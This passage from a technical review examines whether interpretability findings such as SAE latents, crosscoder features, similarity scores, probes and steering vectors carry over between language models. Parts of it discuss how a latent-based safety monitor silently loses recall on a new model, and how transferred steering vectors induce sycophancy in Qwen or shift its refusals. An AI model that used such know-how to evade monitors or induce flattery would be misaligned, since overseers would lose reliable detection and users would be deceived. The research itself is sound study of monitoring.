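About 20% of pairs usually remained, and most comparisons fell between 10% and 30%. The share was 7% for two Llama 3 models and about 50% for Gemma 1 2B and its fine-tuned version.

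The researchers then applied representational-similarity measures to the directions of the remaining latents. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the main score was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. When they paired the same latents at random, the average was 0.009. This difference is good evidence that the matched latents have a related arrangement in the two models.

But the score covers only the pairs that survived the filters. In a Gemma dictionary with 16,384 latents, the surviving 20% is about 3,300, and the score doesn't measure how well the other 13,000 match. Removing the pairs for punctuation and similar tokens also raised the scores significantly, and removing pairs with shared counterparts raised them slightly.

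The 20% is also not an estimate of how many features the models share. Wang and colleagues found that punctuation latents were among the closest matches, yet Lan and colleagues would discard many of them. If one model has a single latent for code and the other has separate latents for Python and C, removing latents that share a counterpart could discard a property that both models represent.

The share of feature pairs that survive also depends heavily on the quality of the SAEs, not just on the models. When Lan and colleagues used Pythia SAEs they had trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only about 2% to 4% of pairs survived. They attribute this to the short training, since the public SAEs were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

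Rare latents are also hard to match reliably. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice, which is too few for a reliable correlation. Lan and colleagues found that their overall results did not change drastically with other numbers of tokens, but this does not show that the matches for individual rare latents are reliable.

### Features found in only one model

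A latent without a match may represent something that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed a crosscoder to find such latents. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one. Their version therefore reserves some latents for each model. If *A* and *B* are the sets reserved for the two models and *S* is the shared set, the loss is

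$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A_{A \cup S} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B_{B \cup S} \rVert^2$$

plus a small term that helps to revive dead latents. The first model's reconstruction can use only latents in *A* or *S*, and the second model's only those in *B* or *S*. A latent in *A* gains nothing by representing the second model's activations.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this on synthetic data. They created 2,048 concepts and gave each of two artificial models 51 that the other lacked. They also randomly transformed the second model's directions to imitate the differences between real models. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was too small for all 2,048 concepts. It also usually gave more false alarms. Some of its reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

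These false alarms show that a latent's presence in a reserved set is weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature. Even if both models had the same features, the crosscoder would still have its reserved latents to fill. The researchers therefore used a separate test on real models. They trained a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered both models by adding each model's version of the direction to its activations as it generated text. If only the first model's behaviour changed in the expected way, the latent received a high exclusivity score.

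The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because the two models divide text into different tokens, they paired activations from matching stretches of text. One latent reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering the model towards this latent produced text resembling propaganda, while steering it away produced a more truthful answer. Narrower Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to other countries.

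One latent reserved for Llama concerned American exceptionalism, and steering towards it made Llama assert American superiority. This latent and the Communist Party latent are among the clearest examples of a difference between two models' features, because steering with either one changed behaviour in its own model but had almost no effect in the other. Both received the highest score for exclusivity.

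Still, most of the reserved latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also depended on the crosscoder's starting weights. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two, so a single run could have missed it.

The researchers knew from earlier work that political differences were likely. More surprisingly, when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found that GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering towards it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party latent, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so this is not independent confirmation.

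Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that "exclusive" refers to a representation, not to a concept. Llama may have learned what the Communist Party's positions are, but it seems to lack a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and has the same effect. A probe trained to detect text that supports those positions might therefore work on both models, even if steering with Qwen's latent works only on Qwen.

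### Different features or different divisions

Most latents match only partially, which could mean either that the models learned different features or that their dictionaries split the same features differently. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity in *SharedSAE* by training one dictionary for several models, but most of the evidence comes from matching separate dictionaries.

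Splitting alone can produce correlations like those in the studies. Suppose a latent in model A is active on 1% of tokens, and a latent in model B is active on a share *q* of those tokens and no others. If both latents are either on or off, their correlation is about √*q*. If model B split A's latent into two equal halves, the best match would therefore have a correlation of about 0.71, close to the median of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found.

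A different feature can give the same correlation if it often occurs with the first. Combining latents helps to distinguish the two cases:

| What model B's dictionary contains | Best single match | Best match after combining latents |
|---|---|---|
| One latent active on the same tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two latents that divide those tokens 60–40 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| An equally common latent for another property, active on 77% of the same tokens | 0.77 | 0.77 |

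As with neuron splitting, a researcher could predict A's latent from a few of B's latents and check the prediction on new text. A good fit on the original text would be weak evidence, because with thousands of latents to choose from, a few could fit by chance. The evidence that the models really differ is strongest when a new readout trained on B's activations also fails to predict A's latent.

For small models trained on the same data, I expect most of the mismatch to come from the SAEs, because about three-quarters of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba also appears between two SAEs for the same model. However, we can learn little about differences between models from a latent that matches poorly even between two SAEs for the same model. Complex latents often have low correlations, so the uncertainty is greatest for many of the properties people most want to monitor.

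The group networks also show that models with the same architecture and training data can have real differences. When one network uses *k* = 3 and another uses *k* = 5, the difference is in the networks themselves and does not come from a dictionary. Language models might differ in similar ways, especially when several internal methods predict text equally well.

### The effect of shared training data

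Bricken et al., Gurnee et al. and Wang et al. each compared models trained on the same text. Shared data could account for much of the agreement, because models learn to represent properties that help them predict their training text. If base64 strings are common in that text, recognising them helps both models predict it.

The latents for "pone" are an example. According to Bricken and colleagues, abbreviations for PLOS journals make up at least one in 10,000 tokens in the Pile, because it contains many scientific papers. A latent for these citations can therefore help two models trained on the Pile predict text, though it would be of little use to a model trained mostly on novels. Its recurrence reflects the contents of the Pile and doesn't show that language models in general have this feature.

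A shared tokenizer can have a similar effect. For example, a model whose tokenizer kept every digit separate would be less likely to distinguish digits from letters in base64. Training the SAEs on the same text may also increase the agreement, since they tend to learn latents for whatever is common in that text.

Bricken and colleagues cite some evidence from models with different training data, in which other researchers had reported similar features. These include neurons for particular regions of the world in models trained on both images and text. But Bricken and colleagues were looking for similarities, so their list of matches doesn't show how many features had no counterpart. The political latents in Qwen and Llama might depend on training data, though Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these latents came from.

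A more direct test would train several models of the same design on each of two text collections that cover different subjects. If features matched as well between models trained on different collections as between models trained on the same one, shared data would be a poor explanation for the agreement. If they matched much less well across collections, researchers could see which features depended on the text.

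Agreement that comes from shared data is still useful to a developer whose next model will train on much of the same text. A detector for base64, for example, is likely to have something to detect in both models. The agreement is more likely to fail when the new model's data or tokenizer changes, so the developer should first check the features most closely tied to the change.

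## Comparing whole representation spaces across models

Some researchers compare models' activations directly, which avoids the mismatch that separate dictionaries cause. They give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs that lie close together in one activation space also lie close together in the other. The resulting scores of representational similarity are central to a dispute about whether models converge as they improve, but even a perfect score would not show that two models have the same features.

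### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, and the paper hypothesizes that better models recover more of that world.

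Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of *n* inputs, they find the *k* closest inputs in each model's activation space and count how many appear in both sets:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in model A. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions because only the identities of the neighbours matter. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions.

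Suppose two models each place five inputs along a line, and *k* is 2:

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 8 | 8 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 10 | 10 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

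The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. Two unrelated spaces would score *k*/(*n* − 1), or 0.5, on average. With *k* = 1, the overlap falls to 0.6, because both models group the animals together but differ in which animals they place closest to each other.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other vision tasks had activations more similar to one another. The team then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia, using each item's 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10). The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

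The highest overlap was only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared on average 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to full overlap is noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, a bias towards simple solutions would stop large models from using their extra capacity to fit the data in complicated ways of their own.

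The argument from capacity depends on one representation being best, but the networks that learned addition modulo 113 had many equally good ones. Suppose one network placed the numbers around a circle so that counting from 0 to 113 went round three times. The nearest neighbours of any number *a* would be *a* + 38 and *a* − 38. In a network that went round five times, they would be *a* + 45 and *a* − 45, so the two networks would share no nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to models that perform many tasks, where one solution may have a clearer advantage.

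They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. Every event has exactly one picture and one description, and a model learns which observations tend to occur together. For certain training objectives, the dot product of the vectors for events *a* and *b* would then be, apart from a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The pointwise mutual information of two events is log 4 if they occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent. If pictures occurred together exactly as often as their descriptions, a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what pictures contain, so the match is not exact. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the overlap.

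### Scores that rise by chance

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarity of every pair of inputs, not just near neighbours. After subtracting the average activation in each model, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of model A's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and $L_{ij}$ the same for model B. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

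CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. For the five inputs above, it is 0.83. Moving the car and the bus 42 units further from the animals in model B would leave every input's set of neighbours the same but raise CKA to 0.91.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two ways larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike.

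The first is width. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular. Each table then has large values on its diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else, so two tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. The expected CKA of two unrelated spaces grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width.

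The second is depth. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, two models with two layers each would pass it 19% of the time. Two models with 12 layers each would almost always pass it. (This assumes that the 144 comparisons are independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller.)

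To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. They recompute the highest score over all layer pairs and repeat this many times. With 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order, including the real one. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

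Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

The calibrated comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations had similar neighbours for each input but not similar distances between them.

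Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging only on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two spaces with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

### Shared links and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, so contrasting their scores cannot show which difference matters. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

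To separate them, they introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the five-input example, model A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. Model B's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The trees share two of four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

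You and colleagues found that tree overlap generally rose with model capability, even after calibration. They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models. If $\tilde D$ is a link's length relative to the other distances in the same model, its weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A - \log \tilde D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ now sets the tolerance. As they made τ smaller, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened, for neighbours as well as trees. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

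The middle setting, τ = 0.01, is already very strict. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. The flattening at this setting is therefore evidence that models don't converge on nearly exact distances, though they could still be converging on approximate ones.

The tree measure is also less global than it appears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, both shared links, dog–wolf and car–bus, join nearest neighbours, while the links between the animals and the vehicles differ between the trees. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. Links between inputs that were not nearest neighbours still matched more often than chance, but Shi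 and colleagues could not establish that this overlap increased with model size.

### Whether calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues also question the result that led to the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the highest CKA score and the highest chance level can come from different pairs of layers. For example, one layer pair might have a score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a score of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum compares 0.50 with a threshold of about 0.40, which gives 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44.

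They show that CKA's average score under shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two sets of activations, a count that gives less weight to dimensions with little variation. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both models, the chance level is about 0.10. At 400, it is about 0.39. If one layer's effective dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score, even though the layers that match best are becoming more alike.

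The test covered four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed the trend in the model families where the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but not in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. Gröger and colleagues' experiment did not include Pythia models. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

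This is a good reason to doubt that the global trend was only an artefact, but it doesn't establish that global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Choosing the layers differently also didn't always stop the trend from reversing. On LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues calibrated every layer pair before taking the maximum, and the trend still reversed, contrary to their prediction.

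Even neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large values before comparing inputs. With this step, the rank correlation between model size and overlap at the middle layer of BLOOMZ was 0.84. When Shi and colleagues left it out, the correlation was −0.92. Because the trend reverses depending on how researchers treat a few extreme values, it is weak evidence about models in general.

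### Coarse and fine agreement

"Local" is also relative to the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%. In a collection of 15 million pictures, the closest 1% would be 150,000, which could easily cover a whole category such as cars.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how neighbour overlap changes as the collection of inputs grows. With 1,024 pictures and captions, a vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.135 for the ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10). With 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.008. When *k* instead grew with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the overlap stayed about the same. The overlap between two vision models or two language models was much more stable, even with a fixed *k*.

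Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. In their view, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is coarse. The trend with capability fits this interpretation, since it disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours out of a million but returned for the nearest 1%.

They also checked whether the trend continued in newer models, and the answer depended on how capability was measured. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. However, this comparison used only one family of vision models.

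Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer descriptions of the pictures, agreement between vision and language models improved up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models or two language models.

Shi and colleagues reply that overlap drops with more inputs at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours are closer when there are more candidates, so the comparison is at a finer scale. The size of the drop also varies greatly between pairs of models. The slopes they report imply that a collection 64 times as large would reduce the overlap by about 91% for vision–language pairs and 58% for pairs of vision models, but by only 4% for pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds.

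Neighbour overlap between vision and language models is above chance, and in the original test it rose with capability. As of October 2026, this is the one part of the original finding that still stands after the four critiques and replies. Whether the models' global geometry also converges remains open. The evidence so far is against convergence between images and text on fine details.

Agreement between language models is more relevant to someone moving a finding from one language model to another. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on captions for pictures of the same category, such as one breed of dog. The models' rankings of caption similarity correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. This is strong evidence that language models can arrange a narrow topic in similar ways, at least for descriptions of pictures.

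### Similar geometry without shared features

A perfect similarity score would not show that two models have the same features. For example, two networks could both place six colours evenly around a circle, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The distance between any two colours would be the same in both networks, so neighbour overlap and CKA would both be 1.

Suppose the first network builds these activations from three features, for red, green and blue. It represents yellow as red plus green, cyan as green plus blue, and magenta as blue plus red. The second network uses features for yellow, cyan and magenta, and represents red, for example, as yellow plus magenta. Both schemes produce the same six activations. But the first network's red feature is active on red, yellow and magenta, while the second's yellow feature is active on yellow, red and green. Their correlation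 is 0.33, and no other pair of features from the two networks has a higher correlation.

A researcher could still train a readout for yellow in either network, because the geometry is the same. An intervention would be less predictable. If the first network's later layers respond only to its red, green and blue features, changing the activation along the yellow direction would affect its red and green features together. Whole-space scores cannot detect this difference because they compare only the activations of one layer in each network, not how the rest of the network uses them.

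Two models can also share all their features and still get a low similarity score. For example, two networks could both represent the three colours and three shapes from earlier, with a perpendicular direction for each. In the first network, the colour features have strength 2 and the shape features have strength 1. In the second, the strengths are reversed. A blue square's nearest neighbours are then the other blue shapes in the first network and the other squares in the second.

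| Example | Neighbour overlap (*k* = 2) | CKA | Best correlation between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour circle, different features | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Same colours and shapes, different strengths | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |

Later layers can compensate for such differences in strength, so the two networks could produce identical outputs. Shi and colleagues found something similar in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. A detail of the training procedure could decide whether two of these networks had the same geometry. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement on CKA, however much data they used. When they added weight decay, which discourages large weights, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples.

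Refinement can be almost invisible in these scores. Suppose 12 of 1,024 inputs are program code, six in Python and six in C. A small network groups all 12 together, while a larger one also separates the two languages. In both networks, the ten nearest neighbours of each code input come from the other 11 code inputs, so the two sets of neighbours are nearly the same. If the networks otherwise order the inputs identically, the average overlap is about 0.95 for code and 1 for everything else, or 0.9995 overall.

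With a thousand times as many inputs, the larger network would place a Python file's ten nearest neighbours all in Python, while the smaller one would place only about half of them there. The overlap on code would fall to about 0.5, but the overall score would still be 0.994 because code is so rare in the collection. To look for refinement, researchers would need to calculate the score within a category, using many examples. A drop would show only that the arrangement had changed, so they would still need readouts and interventions to find out whether the larger network had a new feature for Python.

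### The geometry of 21 emotions

Researchers can also compare how models arrange chosen concepts, instead of comparing whole sets of inputs. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) does this for 20 emotions and a neutral category in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models include a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families.

For each emotion, Jeong averaged a model's activations at the end of short passages describing someone who felt it, then subtracted the average over all 21 categories. He compared the resulting vectors within each model to see, for instance, whether "gloomy" was closer to "sad" than to "angry". This gives 210 similarities per model, which can be compared across models even if their activations have different dimensions.

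Among five of the six families, rank correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between two generations of Llama. Instruction tuning changed little, with correlations of at least 0.92 between the two versions of each model. These results are encouraging for reuse, but Jeong chose the 21 categories in advance. If every model arranged emotions mainly by pleasantness and intensity, those two broad features could produce much of this agreement. The models might still differ in whether they have a separate feature for gloominess.

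Models with similar geometry could also behave differently. The geometries of emotion representations in a Qwen model and a Llama model had a correlation of 0.81, although the two models were at opposite extremes on tests of compliance. Jeong suggests that such differences in behaviour arise from how models use these representations.

The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose correlation with every other model was about 0.20. Its activations nearly all pointed in the same direction, which makes cosine similarities unreliable, so Jeong doesn't treat the low correlation as evidence that its representations of emotions are arranged differently.

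How researchers extract the vectors can matter more than the choice of model. Jeong compared vectors from passages given to a model as input with vectors from text it generated. For a single Mistral model, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.09, far below most of the correlations between different models. A team comparing its new model with published results for an old one should therefore extract both sets of vectors the same way before concluding that the models differ.

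## Tests of whether findings transfer to another model

Similar geometry makes reuse more plausible, but a team still has to test the particular finding it wants to reuse. That finding could be a single direction, a whole dictionary, a feature's description, or a circuit (the set of model components that together perform a task). The team could also reuse only its method and start again on the new model.

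| Carried forward | Addition | Refinement | Merging | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reads the old property but not the new one | May read only some of the old cases | Responds to cases it used to ignore | Fails |
| Dictionary | Has no latent for the new feature | Lumps finer cases together | Keeps latents for a distinction the model no longer makes | Reconstructs badly |
| Description | Stays true, but the catalogue is incomplete | Too broad for the new features | Too narrow for the new feature | May fit a feature with another direction, or none |
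| Circuit | Still works, perhaps alongside a new route | Handles only some of the cases | Its parts serve more tasks than before | No longer explains the behaviour |
| Method | Finds the new feature only if someone has examples of it | Works, but may need finer labels | Works, but cannot recover the lost distinction | Works if the property is still there |

Of these, a direction takes the least work to reuse but is probably the most likely to fail in another model. A method is the most likely to transfer, but it saves the least work because the team has to collect activations and train its probes or dictionaries again.

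### A monitor that misses more cases

Suppose a team monitors a model for insecure code by reading one latent, which catches 95% of the cases. For the next model, the team trains a new dictionary and moves the monitor to the latent that matches the old one best. In the new dictionary, however, narrower latents for particular mistakes, such as passwords written into the code, have taken over 30% of the cases that the old latent caught. The monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches, is now

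$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.665$$

Out of 1,000 insecure files, the monitor now misses 335 instead of 50. The team could easily overlook this if it only checks the alarms. If the monitor still raises 50 false alarms, 93% of its alarms are correct, compared with 95% before. The team would need a test set of known cases to see the decline.

The team could recover some of the loss by adding the narrower latents to the monitor. If it found latents covering half of the missing 30%, recall would rise to about 81%.

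A probe fitted to the full activation space may lose less. If only the dictionary has absorbed the general feature, the network still represents insecure code along one direction, and a probe can read that direction even where the general latent is inactive. If the network itself has replaced the general feature with several narrower ones, a newly trained probe can add up their directions. With *k* perpendicular features of strength 1, the sum of their directions gives a reading of 1 whenever any one of them is present. But the sum is √*k* times as long as a single direction, so it picks up √*k* times as much random noise. The probe's recall could therefore fall slightly even though all the information is still there.

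Either monitor may miss a newly added feature. Suppose the next model can write a kind of insecure code that the old one could not, and this makes up 10% of its insecure files. If neither monitor detects it, the probe's recall falls from 95% to 85.5% and the latent's from 66.5% to about 60%. The probe would still score 95% on the team's old test set.

### Moving a direction through a linear map

To move a direction between models whose activations have different dimensions, researchers run both models on the same text and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

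$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, is a difference between activations. The offset *b* therefore cancels, and a vector δ from model A becomes *M*δ in model B. (The formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the offset too, which would give every transferred vector the same extra push.)

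Transferring a probe from A to B requires a map in the other direction, from B's activations to A's. If the probe scores A's activations as $w^\top h_A$, this second map *N* lets it score B's activations as $w^\top N h_B$. The probe's direction in B is therefore $N^\top w$.

The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose *M* doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and *N* undoes this. The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe, which are 62 degrees apart. They would be identical if the two spaces differed only by a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proposes that language and vision models arrange concepts in approximately the same way, up to a rotation. It tests this by fitting a rotation on some concepts and using it to steer with others.

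Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred both probing and steering directions among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text, then tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment, giving 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

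The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance score. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. But the percentages for probes understate the loss. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, keeping 85% of its above-chance part gives 0.90, so the transferred probe misranks about 10% of pairs of examples, compared with 3% for the target's own probe. On a scale that allows for this, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, a larger share than the steering vectors in only 9 of the 12 combinations.

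Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text. Nine combinations were inconclusive under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for calling a direction shared. The result is encouraging for probes of broad properties, but it provides little evidence about the effects of model growth because the three models are similar in size.

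Joshi and colleagues warn that an accurate probe may be a poor guide to intervention, and this also held for truthfulness within each model. The best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements did. A team whose detector works on the next model therefore still needs to test any intervention that uses the same direction.

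### Steering larger models with directions from smaller ones

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) describes how to transfer a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models steered the 8-billion-parameter version, usually with effects similar to those of the original vectors.

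*VERS* (2026) reports transfer across the largest gap in model size. A direction from Qwen3 1.7B made larger Qwen3 models write fewer tokens and fewer paragraphs expressing doubt when they reasoned. It worked at every size tested, up to a model with 235 billion parameters, almost 140 times as many as the source. This is good evidence that at least one useful direction still works after a large increase in scale, but all the models came from one family with one tokenizer, and the researchers tuned the steering strength for each model.

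The same work also tried to reuse a tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. On the 1.7B model, the rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance. On two larger models, using linear maps between the activation spaces, they kept only 33% to 39%, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A single direction can therefore transfer well even when a tool for describing the whole activation does not.

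Even similar properties can differ in how well they transfer. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B that make a model answer in a particular language. The vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

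Researchers can also translate a direction through a shared dictionary, such as a crosscoder, instead of a linear map. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with Llama vectors for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour. For each vector, they found the shared latents with the most similar directions in Llama, then took a weighted average of those latents' directions in Qwen. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users, much as the original did with Llama. None of the three vectors had a similarity above 0.38 to any single latent, so the crosscoder had not already learned any of them as a single latent. But political latents from the same two models had almost no effect when transferred, so success with one direction does not show that another will transfer.

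### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs from the smaller model to the larger one. They mapped each of the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's SAE, and mapped the reconstruction back. Because the maps are linear apart from fixed offsets, these three steps amount to a new SAE for the larger model, with each latent's encoder and decoder directions mapped into the larger model's space.

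The transferred SAE was much worse than one trained on the larger model. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, so the transferred latents can read and write within at most 2,304 of them. If a new feature of the larger model lies in the remaining dimensions, the transferred SAE cannot represent it, however many latents it has.

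The maps lost information even without an SAE. When the researchers fed mapped activations from Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of the 9B model, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model and 2.52 for the 2B model when each ran normally. The result was better for GPT-2 Small and Medium, where the loss was about equal to the smaller model's.

A transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues used one to initialise an SAE for Pythia 160M, training needed 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high level of explained variance. The team would still have to check the latents' descriptions afterwards, because the latents can change during the extra training.

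Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of latents transferred between the two GPT-2 models. They used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classed a latent as structural if it was active on every version, as a latent for the last comma in a list would be, and as semantic otherwise. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use most of their new dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. That would be a form of addition or refinement, and monitors for grammar would then transfer more reliably than monitors for specialised knowledge. However, the evidence comes from correlations in one pair of old models, and the rewriting method sometimes misclassified latents.

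### From a base model to its chat version

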